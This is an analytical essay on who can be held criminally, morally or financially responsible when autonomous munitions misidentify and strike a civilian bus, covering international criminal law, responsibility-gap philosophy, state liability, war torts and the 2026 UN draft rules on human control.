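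Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, defend the opposite view. As Spadaro presents their argument, control over an autonomous weapon resembles control over soldiers, because a superior can direct, restrict, replace or withdraw both. They also think the weapon need only carry out the physical part of the crime. They rely on cases where a subordinate escapes punishment because of an excuse, such as diminished mental capacity, but the superior can still be responsible for failing to prevent the act.

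Spadaro replies that excuses are exceptions for people who could normally be guilty, and a machine can never be guilty. In practice the extension would also make a superior liable for any unlawful harm a machine caused, even if no one below them had a guilty mind. Akkus, in the doctoral thesis *Autonomous Weapon Systems Under International Law* (2020), likewise finds it impracticable to use command responsibility here.

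The objection defeats Miller's claim about liability but not the definition of control. Designers can build weapons that commanders can understand, limit and investigate, even though the weapons are not soldiers. Spadaro derives similar duties from the same doctrine, arguing that a superior should train operators to understand the weapon and its likely malfunctions, set limits on area and time, and obtain reports on each attack. After a first malfunction, both superior and operator are on notice, and the superior may have to withdraw the weapon until it is fixed. Unlike Miller, Spadaro would hold the superior responsible under Article 28 only if a human subordinate then committed a crime with the weapon.

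Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, so a commander who tells the operator less makes it harder to prove. Suppose the commander in the bus case knew the error rate and kept it from the operator. The operator, not knowing the rate, committed no crime, so the commander cannot be held responsible for one. A prosecutor would instead have to charge the commander for directing the attack.

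In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) want judges to adapt command responsibility and the rules on accomplices to software that recommends targets. These rules fit such software better than they fit autonomous weapons, because an analyst who approves a recommendation is a human subordinate who can commit a crime.

### Intent and knowledge

Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge unless another rule provides otherwise. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". They know of a circumstance if they are aware that it exists. Spadaro and Coco both report that the ICC's appeal judges in the Lubanga case interpreted the standard for future events as virtual certainty.

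The most relevant war crime is intentionally directing an attack against civilians. The Case Matrix Network, which collects international criminal case law, summarizes the mental element as requiring that the perpetrator intentionally directed an attack, intended civilians to be its object, was aware that they were civilians, and was aware of the facts that made the situation an armed conflict. Gaeta notes that the ICC does not require anyone to have died, so the deaths on the bus are neither required for the crime nor proof of it.

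Nobody had more influence over the mission in the bus case than the commander. But if the commander expected the munitions to hit only armoured vehicles, they could have had that control without intending to attack civilians, because control concerns what a person was able to do, while intent and knowledge concern what they wanted or expected to happen.

It is harder to judge a commander who knew that 29% of the vehicles the software flags would be civilian. If each munition destroys one flagged vehicle at random, and errors are independent, the risk depends heavily on how many munitions the commander sends:

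| Munitions sent | Chance of hitting at least one civilian vehicle |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29% |
| 3 | 64% |
| 5 | 81% |
| 10 | 97% |

A commander who uses one munition takes a serious risk of hitting a civilian vehicle, but that result is far from virtually certain. If the commander uses ten, they will almost certainly hit some civilian vehicle, although the chance for any particular bus is never above 2%. A prosecutor could argue that a commander who knew this was aware that civilians would be hit in the ordinary course of events. The defence could reply that the crime requires civilians to be the object of the attack, and that the commander's object was always armoured vehicles. Article 30 does not specify whether judges should assess the risk for one bus, one munition or the whole mission.

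The Rome Statute also makes it a crime to launch an attack knowing it will cause clearly excessive incidental harm to civilians. This charge might fit the case of the commander with ten munitions better, because it does not require wanting to hit civilians. But the harm from a strike aimed at a bus is incidental only if the whole mission counts as one attack, and lawyers disagree about whether it does. Gaeta points out that the ICC can prosecute this crime only in an international armed conflict, and the bus case does not specify whether the conflict is between states.

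### The dispute over recklessness

A reckless person foresees a substantial and unjustified risk and goes ahead anyway. Coco gives the example of a general who knows that an autonomous weapon has previously mistaken civilians for combatants, dismisses the concern under pressure for results, and deploys it in a city, where it destroys a school. The general did not want this to happen and was not certain that it would.

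Under the Yugoslavia tribunal's approach, the general could be guilty. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully", and the ICRC's commentary defines that word to include recklessness. The tribunal adopted this reading in the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general who commanded forces besieging Sarajevo. *Recklessness Intent and War Crimes* (2021), which assesses whether recklessness is enough, traces the recklessness test to that case.

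The tribunal's wording was not entirely consistent. In passages that the Case Matrix Network reproduces, the Galić trial judges accepted it as enough that the perpetrator "should have been aware" of the victims' civilian status, which sounds like negligence. The appeal judges in a later case, Strugar, said that recklessness was enough but "mere negligence" was not.

The ICC's rules are stricter. According to Gaeta, its Elements of Crimes, the document that spells out each offence, require intent about both the attack and its civilian object. Marta Bo, a researcher in international criminal law, examines the consequences in *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021). As Gaeta quotes the argument, most indiscriminate attacks would be punishable if judges read "intentionally" to include *dolus eventualis*, the most serious risk-taking, in which a person foresees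 a result and accepts that it may happen, but most would not be if judges insisted on intent in the strict sense.

| The commander's state of mind | Yugoslavia tribunal | ICC, on the strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to hit civilians | Guilty | Guilty |
| Is virtually certain that civilians will be the object of a strike | Guilty | Probably guilty |
| Foresees a serious risk to civilians and accepts it | Guilty | Not guilty |
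| Never considers a risk that was obvious | Probably not guilty | Not guilty |
| Takes care and makes an honest mistake | Not guilty | Not guilty |

(The table assumes that the prosecutor can prove everything else.)

Bo thinks the broader reading better captures what is wrong with knowingly accepting a risk to civilians in an AI-supported attack. But Bo concludes that even this lower standard would not be met in most cases where people and machines work together, because autonomy changes what users perceive and understand. For example, an operator whose screen shows only "armoured vehicle" may never become aware of the risk they must knowingly accept to be reckless. A recklessness standard would therefore help convict a commander who read the test report, but not one who trusted the munitions without asking about them.

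Kevin Jon Heller, another international lawyer, doubts that this is a special problem. A soldier who kills civilians by mistake commits no war crime either, so Heller thinks the accountability gap created by autonomous weapons is worrying only if it is larger than the existing one. Bo replies in *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that the existing gap is not inevitable, and that such comparisons are misleading because errors come from people and machines working together.

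Heller is right that the law should not punish honest mistakes more harshly because a machine was involved. But a soldier's mistake is usually a single event whose likelihood nobody measured in advance. If a laboratory has measured the munition's error rate and an officer has accepted it, the strike on the bus looks less like an accident and more like a known risk of the mission.

### Developers and work done before the war

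War crimes can occur only in connection with an armed conflict, but most weapons software is written in peacetime. In 2014, McFarland and McCormack examined whether developers could be liable for war crimes. Citing their article, Spadaro writes that a prosecutor would have to show that humanitarian law applied at the relevant time and that the developer's crime had a connection, or "nexus", to the conflict. The prosecutor would also have to prove the mental element and show that the developer's work caused the crime.

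Gaeta concludes that programmers cannot, in principle, be responsible for war crimes when a weapon fails, because their work usually comes before the war and has no link to a particular conflict. Bo disagrees, arguing that programmers partly decide how a weapon will comply with the law and react to its surroundings, and that this control continues while other people use the weapon. Programmers could therefore be responsible if they were able to understand and foresee the risk of a crime.

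Bo treats programming as a form of control. This explains how a programmer can influence a strike years later, but it does not show that the programmer did anything connected to the war in which the strike happens. A programmer who wrote general software for recognising vehicles, long before anyone expected a conflict, would be hard to prosecute for war crimes. Gaeta's objection is weaker if the programmer works during the war, for example by updating target profiles each time the enemy changes its disguises.

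A prosecutor could instead charge the developer with aiding and abetting. Coco explains that, in the case law of the Yugoslavia tribunal and similar courts, the help must have a substantial effect on the crime but can be remote from it in time and place. That eases the problem of timing, but the ICC also requires the helper to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, whereas under customary law knowledge may be enough. There must also be a war crime to assist, and there is none if the commander and the operator both lacked the mental element.

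### The four people in the bus case

On the facts given so far, a court could not convict any of the four of a war crime, because the result depends on what each of them knew, and the case does not specify that.

The commander directed the attack and had effective control over the operator. A commander who wanted civilians to die would be guilty as a principal under any reading of the law. If the commander knew the 29% figure and sent ten munitions anyway, prosecutors would have an arguable case at the ICC and a stronger one under the Yugoslavia tribunal's approach. A commander who never asked about errors may well avoid conviction. Spadaro notes that breaching the duty to take precautions is not in itself a crime under international law, though it can make the state responsible.

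**The operator** launched the munitions and so carried out the attack, but probably did not know the error rate unless they had seen the test report or watched earlier munitions of the same type strike buses. The operator had no effective control over anyone, so Article 28 does not apply to them. But if the operator committed a crime, the commander could also be responsible for failing to prevent or punish it.

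An operator with a live link to the weapon might also be criminally responsible for failing to stop it. Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* summarises an article in which Bo asks whether such a failure is a crime by omission, using almost the same example, a weapon programmed to attack tanks that attacks a bus full of civilians. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) distinguishes an operator who did not perceive the risk from one who foresaw it and let the attack continue. The second would be much easier to convict, provided that they had a duty to abort. An armed force that removes the link also removes this route to responsibility, because nobody can then stop the attack.

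**The official** approved the weapon but neither directed this attack nor commanded the operator. Approving a weapon despite a poor test result is not enough to make the official criminally responsible for the attack. If the official hid the result so that the commander could use the munitions against civilians, the official could be an accomplice or even a joint perpetrator. Gaeta suggests that the duty to review new weapons might bind the individuals who carry out the review as well as the state. A serious failure could then be a separate crime, but Gaeta presents this as a hypothesis that needs more work.

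**The programmer** is the least likely of the four to face conviction. Conviction would be more likely if the programmer had written the profile for this war and knew that it matched buses and that the commander intended to use it on a road full of them. If the programmer had subordinates, such as a team that deliberately removed a safeguard, Article 28 could apply to the programmer as their superior, but only if their conduct was itself a war crime.

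Somebody else could also be responsible for the strike. Coco describes a cyber specialist who secretly alters the training data of an enemy's weapon so that it will attack civilians and discredit the enemy. If someone had done that to these munitions, all four people might be innocent, and the specialist could be the direct perpetrator if a court accepted tampering with data as an "attack". The specialist would have had no authority over the mission and no part in launching it, but would be the only person who intended the munition to hit the bus.

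## Whether accountability needs control at all

A criminal court might not convict anyone for the deaths on the bus. Some philosophers conclude that armed forces should not use weapons that can leave nobody responsible. Several lawyers instead look for a party, usually the state, that can owe the victims' families compensation without having controlled the weapon.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in 2004. When an ordinary machine works as its manufacturer specified, we usually hold its operator responsible for what it does. Matthias argued that this practice fails for machines that learn, because nobody has enough control over their actions to take responsibility for them. *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024) points out that Matthias still thought we cannot do without such machines.

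### Sparrow's argument

Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, drew a much stricter conclusion for war. Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It makes no targeting error. It has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or that it wants revenge for destroyed robots. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks whom we should charge here. The argument runs as follows:

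1. An army may use a weapon only if people can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes, especially civilian deaths.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they disclosed the weapon's limits, or if it makes choices that they could neither control nor predict.
3. The commander is not responsible if orders influence the weapon's choices but do not determine them.
4. The machine is not responsible, because responsibility implies the possibility of punishment, and nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.
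5. There is no other suitable candidate, so an army may not use the weapon.

Sparrow defends the first premise mainly as a matter of respect. Killing enemies without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. The premise also has a practical basis, since nobody can prosecute war crimes without identifying the people responsible. Sparrow thinks anti-personnel mines are immoral partly because nobody takes responsibility for deciding whom they kill.

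Sparrow thinks the closest comparison to autonomous weapons is child soldiers. Children are independent enough that the adults who send them to fight do not fully control them, but children are not mature enough to bear responsibility themselves. If we hold the commander responsible for an autonomous weapon anyway, we risk punishing an officer for something outside their control.

The argument applies to fewer weapons than its conclusion suggests. Sparrow accepts that using a merely unpredictable weapon is like firing long-range artillery. The officer who orders the fire knows that shells may land off target and remains responsible if they do. The munitions in the bus case seem to be unpredictable only in this sense, since they compare sensor readings with a stored profile and have no aims of their own. Munitions that kept learning in the field might be closer to Sparrow's aircraft, but Sparrow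 says only that "at some point" holding the commander responsible becomes unfair.

### Does someone always have to be responsible?

Sparrow accepts that nobody is responsible for some accidental deaths, and objects only to weapons that typically cause such deaths. One can still doubt his first premise. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a handbook chapter, treats it as an open question whether responsibility gaps arise and whether they would be a problem if they did. Crootof's *War Torts* (2016) points out that a weapon's legality has never depended on whether a court can hold an individual accountable for the violations that follow from its use. That is correct, but Sparrow's premise is a moral claim rather than a legal one.

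Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think Sparrow makes an "anthropomorphic mistake" by reasoning from what we would say if a human had dropped the bombs. If the weapon lacks moral understanding, they argue, we should compare it with a young child, and we do not think morality has failed when nobody blames a young child. But the comparison does not help armies much, because although we excuse children who kill in war, we also think it is wrong to send them.

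The premise is easier to accept if "responsible" means answerable. A person is answerable for a death if others may demand an explanation, and perhaps an apology, even if that person deserves no blame. This would meet the relatives' claim to know who killed the victims and why.

### What the commander controls

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, uses this sense of responsibility to attack the third premise. On Himmelreich's definition, a commander controls whether an outcome occurs if there is an order such that:

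- if the commander gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations;
- if the commander did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

The commander in the bus case did not have this control over the strike on the bus, because the same order on a very similar afternoon might have led the munition to hit a tank, another bus or nothing. Himmelreich calls such a strike a "particular outcome" and distinguishes it from a "probabilistic outcome", which is that the weapon is in use and may strike some target or none. The commander did control the probabilistic outcome, because no munition would have flown without the order.

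Himmelreich compares this to a killer who starts a machine that will kill one of two victims at random. The killer does not control which victim dies, but is obviously responsible. In another example, the leader of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, and both the climber and a ranger die. The leader wanted both to survive and may have done nothing wrong, but still has to answer for taking the risk.

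Three claims about the bus case cannot all be true: the commander did not control the strike on the bus, responsibility requires control, and the commander is responsible for the strike. Himmelreich denies that the commander is responsible for the strike and says the commander is responsible for taking a risk instead. Others deny that responsibility requires control and trace responsibility back to an earlier choice that the commander did control, as with the drunk driver.

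Himmelreich's probabilistic outcome has very little content, though. A deployed weapon is certain to strike either some target or none, so control over this outcome amounts to control over whether to deploy the weapon, which everyone in the debate already accepts the commander had.

The idea is more useful if we describe the outcome as a level of risk. If the commander sends five munitions, the chance of hitting at least one civilian vehicle is about 81% at the looser software setting and about 21% at the stricter one. If the commander sends none, the chance is zero. Someone who could choose among these levels of risk has a lot to explain, even if nobody could have predicted which vehicle the munitions would hit.

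Himmelreich admits that control is only part of responsibility, and that blame also depends on what the person knew. He thinks this condition is usually easy to meet because everyone knows that weapons make mistakes. But knowing that mistakes happen is different from knowing that 29% of the flagged vehicles are civilian. The general knowledge is enough to make the commander answerable, but blame depends on whether the commander knew the specific figure or failed to ask for it.

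### Accepting the blame in advance

Taddeo and Blanchard agree with Sparrow that individuals must be responsible and that unpredictability makes it unfair to impose responsibility on them. They suggest that those who design, develop or deploy a weapon could instead agree beforehand to take the blame for whatever it does, including what nobody foresaw. They call this a "moral gambit". It has to be voluntary, so nobody can be required to accept it because of their rank or an order, and the armed forces must give people the information to understand the risk.

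Taddeo and Blanchard allow the gambit of accepting blame for a weapon's actions only when the weapon is non-lethal. With a lethal weapon, the person who accepts the blame is gambling with other people's lives, which Taddeo and Blanchard consider impermissible however willing that person is. They therefore reach much the same conclusion as Sparrow about lethal weapons, which matter most.

A strength of the proposal is that nobody could deploy a weapon and afterwards say that its behaviour was not their concern. However, Taddeo and Blanchard classify weapons by the purpose of their use, and count the destruction of equipment as a non-lethal purpose. A commander could therefore say that the munitions in the bus case were meant to destroy vehicles, although armoured vehicles usually have crews. Willingness to take the blame also does not show that someone deserves it. If a junior operator volunteered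 to answer for everything, a court would still have to ask what the commander and the official had known.

### Gaps in control

In *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023), Hindriks and Veluwenkamp argue that there are no responsibility gaps and that the real problem is a gap in control. In their later article, they give two main reasons for denying that responsibility gaps exist.

Their first argument is logical. They define a responsibility gap as a case where blame is fitting for what a machine did, but it is impossible to blame any human. If blame is fitting, they argue, there is a reason to assign it, and there can be no reason to do what is impossible. Blame therefore cannot be both fitting and impossible to assign. This rules out a responsibility gap as they define it, but Sparrow doesn't need that definition. He can say that nobody deserves blame for the bombing, and that an army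 should not use weapons that regularly kill people without anyone deserving blame.

The second, more practical reason is that some deaths are accidents for which nobody is to blame, while others are indirectly the fault of people who get overlooked because they were nowhere near the event. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call the designers, manufacturers and regulators of a machine its "enablers". If a self-driving car crashes because its engineers were negligent, they are to blame even though nobody was driving. This weakens Sparrow's second premise, although Sparrow had already made an exception for negligent programmers.

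A control gap exists when the causal control that an agent actually has falls short of the moral control it should have, or should at least imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A munition does not have that ability, but its makers can build it to behave as if it did, for example by making it hold fire when it detects a bus. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that the enablers have a duty to close control gaps. They can do this with safety engineering, meaningful human control or rules about where people may use the machine. (A fourth way, giving the machine moral agency of its own, is much more speculative.)

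This approach has the advantage of applying before anyone dies. In the bus case, the official would have had to ask whether munitions that flag 2% of civilian vehicles were safe enough to use near public roads. If they were not, the official should have refused approval, required the stricter setting or restricted where commanders could send the munitions.

It is less clear how much risk is too much. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that a control gap exists when a machine exposes others to a morally unacceptable risk, and that an accident for which nobody is to blame falls within the acceptable range. But we have to know whether the risk was acceptable before we can tell whether the official is to blame. The reasoning could be circular unless a regulator or a court sets the acceptable level of risk separately.

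*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes dividing the old concept of a responsibility gap into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The distinction would be useful to an investigator. For example, the armed forces need better records if nobody can find out who approved the looser setting, but they need a different weapon if the approver is known and the munitions still cannot recognise a bus.

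### Why a state answers for its armed forces

State responsibility avoids much of this dispute because it depends on attribution and breach, not on any individual's guilt. Crootof explains that a responsible state must make full reparation for the injury. According to Alternatives Humanitaires (2026), the UN's work on these weapons clearly reaffirms that a state remains responsible when it deploys AI in armed conflict.

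Attribution is simple when regular forces launch the weapon. Armed forces are organs of the state, so their conduct is the state's conduct. Under Additional Protocol I, a state answers for everything that members of its armed forces do, even if they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. (The United States, which has not joined the protocol, makes an exception for their "private" acts.) To establish attribution, a claimant in the bus case would only have to show that the state's own forces launched the munition, not that anyone controlled it.

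The law of state responsibility does not require control over the weapon for an attack to be attributed to the state, but the claimant would still have to prove a breach, and control is relevant to that. If the commander failed to take feasible precautions, the state broke its obligations. To decide what was feasible, a court has to ask what the commander could have learned and changed before launch. If the commander did everything feasible and the strike was an honest mistake, there may be no breach and therefore no duty to pay.

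The breach could also have occurred earlier, if the official approved the munitions without a proper legal review. A claimant can combine what different officials knew and did, which is a considerable advantage over a criminal trial, where the prosecutor must prove the mental element against a particular person.

### When the attacker is a proxy

Control matters for attribution when a state works through a group outside its armed forces. International courts have used two tests for this, and both concern control over people.

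The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which decides disputes between states, set out the stricter test in 1986. Nicaragua had sued the United States for supporting the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government. The judges held that the United States would be responsible for the contras' violations only if it had "effective control" of the operations in which those violations occurred. Financing, training and equipping the rebels was not enough, and neither was helping to select their targets and plan their whole campaign. But the United States was responsible for what its own agents did, which included laying mines in Nicaraguan ports.

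The Yugoslavia tribunal used a looser test in 1999, in the appeal of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb convicted of crimes against civilians. To decide whether the war in Bosnia was international, the judges asked whether Yugoslavia had "overall control" of the Bosnian Serb forces. A state has overall control of an organised armed group if it pays for or equips the group and also helps to organise, coordinate or plan its military activities, even if it doesn't direct each operation.

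In a 2007 case about the genocide at Srebrenica, the ICJ rejected overall control as a test for state responsibility, though it accepted that the test might be suitable for deciding whether a conflict is international. It did not attribute the killings to Serbia but held that Serbia had broken its own duty to prevent genocide. A state can therefore be responsible for failing to use its influence over a group even when it did not control the group's actions.

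Suppose a state gives the munitions in the bus case to an allied militia, and a militia member launches them. If the state only supplied and trained the militia, it would meet neither test. If it also helped plan the militia's campaign, it might have overall control, but the ICJ would still ask whether the state controlled this particular operation.

Software could make it harder to distinguish supplying a weapon from directing its use. A state's engineers might write the target profile years in advance, which looks much like supplying equipment. But if they also set the search area for each mission through a remote link, they would be directing the operation, which would be good evidence of effective control in the ICJ's sense. They might even be taking part in the attack as the state's own agents. No court appears to have decided such a case.

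### War torts

A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation. Crootof proposes calling a serious violation of international humanitarian law a "war tort" when it makes a state responsible. An attack could be both a war crime and a war tort, just as a punch can lead to both a prosecution and a lawsuit.

Most of the law behind this already exists, but Crootof thinks seventy years of building criminal courts have drawn attention away from it. Before that, states usually paid other states for violations of the laws of war, and courts rarely tried individuals. People now call almost any shocking attack a war crime, which suggests someone must be guilty. With autonomous weapons, a serious violation may occur without a guilty person. Crootof imagines an armed vessel that patrols a set area for enemy warships and sinks a cruise ship, although nobody acted intentionally or recklessly.

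Crootof compares the rise of autonomous weapons to the Industrial Revolution, when machines began to injure large numbers of strangers whom nobody meant to hurt. Tort law developed to make those who carried out useful but dangerous activities pay for the harm they caused. Crootof would make the state pay for harm caused by autonomous weapons because it has the money and chooses which weapons to develop, buy and use.

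It can help to start with the state's responsibility, as an accident with a crewed aircraft shows. In 1998 a US military jet on a training flight in Italy cut the cable of a ski lift, killing twenty people. Crootof quotes a letter from Senator Charles Robb, who argued that it might never be clear which individual act caused the accident but that the United States was ultimately responsible. Robb wanted it to compensate the families.

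*War Torts* (Crootof, 2022), a later article with the same main title, goes further. Crootof argues that the law of war has a built-in gap because nobody is liable for lawful but unintended harm to civilians, however terrible. States should therefore pay for civilian harm from lawful attacks as well. The families in the bus case would not have to prove that the commander had been careless, only that the state's attack killed their relatives.

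A duty to pay could also change which settings armed forces choose. At the looser setting, the software flags 3.42 more civilian vehicles per mission on average than at the stricter one, and 1.5 more military vehicles. Suppose that the munitions strike everything the software flags, the state pays *C* for each civilian vehicle, and destroying a military vehicle is worth *V* to it. The stricter setting is then cheaper whenever:

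3.42*C* > 1.5*V*, or *C* > 0.44*V*

If the state pays no compensation, the looser setting always looks better on this calculation. If it pays more than about 44% of what it would spend to destroy an armoured vehicle, the stricter setting looks better. The model is crude, because governments care about civilian deaths for reasons other than cost, and an army that is losing a war may not care what it will have to pay later. It also shows a danger in basing compensation on lost earnings, because deaths in a poor country will then cost the state very little.

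### Suing the manufacturer

The families could also sue the company that made the munitions. Rethinking SLIC considers negligence claims against manufacturers and notes that tort law does not require the same mental element as criminal law. The families would have to prove that the company was careless to win a negligence claim, but strict product liability would usually require only proof that a defect caused the harm.

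A weapon with a 2% error rate is not obviously defective. If the company disclosed the rate, it could argue, as Sparrow does about programmers, that the buyer accepted the risk. American courts often ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, so the families could point to the stricter setting, which flags a tenth as many civilian vehicles. The company might answer that this setting misses more tanks, or that it offered both settings and the armed forces chose the looser one.

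Many claims would fail before reaching these questions. As Crootof notes, writers who discuss domestic tort claims over autonomous weapons, including Human Rights Watch (2015), have concentrated on the practical obstacles. Several are legal immunities:

- American law excludes claims against the government that arise from combatant activities in wartime.
- In 1988, in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, the US Supreme Court protected many military suppliers from claims over defective designs. A Marine had drowned in a helicopter whose escape hatch opened outwards. A supplier avoids liability if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier disclosed any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.
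- States are generally immune from lawsuits in other countries over what their armed forces do in war. In 2012 the ICJ held that Italian courts had violated Germany's immunity by hearing claims over Nazi war crimes.

Under the rule in *Boyle*, the company in the bus case might owe nothing if the official knew the error rate and approved the design anyway. The families might be unable to sue the government either. Victims cannot bring a case to the ICJ, so they would need their own government to bring one, and both states would have to accept the court's jurisdiction.

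### Money and guilt

The case for making states pay is strongest when nobody has committed a crime. Victims' families need money whether or not anyone is guilty, and a court can order a state to pay without stretching criminal law to find a defendant. Crootof warns against making negligence in war a crime, arguing that careless mistakes are so common in war that every commander would become a war criminal, and prosecutions would either look political or never happen.

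But paying compensation does not establish anyone's guilt. The Nuremberg judges said that crimes against international law "are committed by men, not by abstract entities". When a state pays, the money comes from taxpayers, and the commander who ignored the test report may lose nothing. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians who died on Flight 655, but it did not admit liability, and the captain who shot the plane down had already received a medal for his time in command.

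Crootof argues that state compensation and individual liability should exist side by side, and that a state's payment should not protect a person who acted intentionally or recklessly. This is right in principle, but a government may offer money partly to end awkward questions, so compensation should come with an investigation and a public explanation. If the commander took every reasonable precaution, the commander is not guilty, and compensation does not take the place of punishment.

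### Blame for the nearest operator

The wish to find a guilty person can also lead people to blame the wrong one. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warns that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the human closest to the failure, even if that person had little control over the system. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Here the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers.

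A civilian case shows how blame can be distributed. In 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber criminally, although federal investigators later criticised its safety procedures. The safety driver, who had been looking away from the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The driver had neglected real duties, so this was not simply scapegoating, but the company had designed a job that consisted mostly of watching a machine that rarely required intervention.

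The operator in the bus case is in a worse position than that driver, who could at least have braked. Even with the live link considered earlier, the operator might have too little time or information to prevent the strike. A rule that a person must approve every attack could therefore produce more convictions of junior soldiers without making the people who chose the software any more careful. Investigators can reduce this risk by asking what each person could have changed before they ask who is logged as approving the attack.

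### Who pays and who is punished for the bus

The table assumes that a state's regular forces launched the munitions:

| Route | What someone must prove | Who pays | Who is punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| War crimes trial | A person's part in a crime, with the required mental element | Possibly the convicted person | The convicted person, if there is one |
| State responsibility | A breach of the state's obligations | The state | Nobody |
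| War torts, 2016 proposal | A serious violation of humanitarian law | The state | Nobody |
| War torts, 2022 proposal | That the attack harmed civilians | The state | Nobody |
| Negligence claim | That the company's carelessness caused the deaths | The company, unless it is immune | Nobody |
| Product liability | That a defect caused the deaths | The company, unless it is immune | Nobody |

Under existing law, the state would probably owe reparation whether the commander launched knowing the error rate or launched without asking about it, but only the commander who knew would be at much risk of conviction.

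The passengers' families do worst if everyone was careful and the munition struck the bus because of a fault that no reasonable test would have found. Nobody would go to prison, and the state might not have broken any obligation. A product liability claim could succeed in theory, but the supplier's immunity might defeat it. Only Crootof's 2022 proposal would reliably give the families compensation, and states have not adopted it.

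## How governments' draft rules define control

The families' claim against the state would be easier if a treaty required human control over autonomous weapons, because the lack of control could then be the breach. No treaty does so yet, and the closest text is a set of draft elements that the Group of Governmental Experts adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026. These are building blocks for possible rules and are not binding. France had reminded the other delegations the day before that "this text is not a treaty", according to the United Nations' transcript of the session, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

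### Which weapons the elements cover

The adopted characterisation, outlined in the first section, applies to weapons and technological components "operating together". Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". The Chair said the new words have the same meaning, but Aurel Sari doubts this in EJIL: Talk!. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery that can fire without that data. The station arguably operates together with the battery without being functionally integrated with it.

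The difference matters more for networks, in which one sensor may find a target, a distant computer may check it and any of several launchers may fire. Sari points out that it is not always possible to list the parts of such a system in advance. The munitions in the bus case avoid this problem because they carry their own sensors and software. But if a remote server had classified the bus, a court would first have to decide whether the server was part of the weapon that people were supposed to control.

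### From "meaningful human control" to "control and human judgment"

Article 36's phrase, "meaningful human control", spread widely, but the United States never accepted it. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), more than 70 states at the Group's March 2026 session supported a binding standard of either "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The Chair's draft, known as the rolling text, uses the second phrase. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a background paper on the phrase. Delegations were still debating its meaning in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025).

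Supporters of new rules wanted a standard of this kind for legal reasons. The Chair told Reuters, in a story that ThePrint carried, that they hoped to close supposed accountability gaps, since humanitarian law places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines. Opponents argued that existing law was enough and that no single threshold could fit every weapon.

The longer phrase looks like a compromise between them. "Meaningful" suggests a minimum that every weapon must meet, while "context-appropriate" lets the amount of control vary with the mission. American policy uses the word "judgment", which means something different from control. A commander who studies the roads carefully before launching munitions that nobody can recall has exercised judgment but has no control after the launch. It is also possible to control every strike with very little judgment, as an operator does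 when approving each one in four seconds.

The December 2025 draft of the *Rolling text* (2025), from the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), states that human judgment and control "is needed to ensure" that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. Control is therefore a means to compliance, and a government could argue that a weapon that reliably complied on its own, such as an interceptor far out at sea, would need very little control.

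Campaigners wanted more than the draft rules offered. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. This claim is too strong for state responsibility, since a state can owe reparation for what its forces do whether or not anyone controlled the weapon. It is more plausible for individuals, who can argue in their defence that they could neither foresee nor prevent what the weapon did.

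The adopted report seems to have changed the wording again. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* preparatory meeting, held a week later, the Chair summarised the report as requiring "control and human judgment". Turkey had used the same words shortly before the report's adoption. Unlike "human judgment and control", this phrase requires only the judgment to be human. The Group may have changed the wording to accommodate the United States, which had refused the term "human control" in March.

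The new order allows the engineer's meaning of control. A government could say that a munition steering itself toward a goal set by people is under control, and that the commander exercised human judgment when planning the mission. Turkey's statement in the United Nations transcript of 4 September is consistent with this reading. Turkey understands the words to create no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and not to require constant direct human control in every phase of use.

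### Wording lost in the last two days

On 3 September the Chair removed a paragraph on making and acquiring weapons. Under the December draft, states "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" autonomous weapons that they cannot use lawfully, with narrow exceptions for training and countermeasures. The Chair explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" risked weakening states' existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal.

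A smaller edit affects what a prosecutor could prove. The December draft would have required states to ensure that a weapon's capabilities, limitations and likely effects "are understood". The Chair changed this to ensuring that they can be understood, because understanding is difficult to ensure. In the bus case, a state could satisfy the softer version by putting the error rate in a readable test report that the commander never opened. The report would help to show that the commander should have known about the danger, but not that the commander did know, which a prosecutor at the International Criminal Court would usually need to prove.

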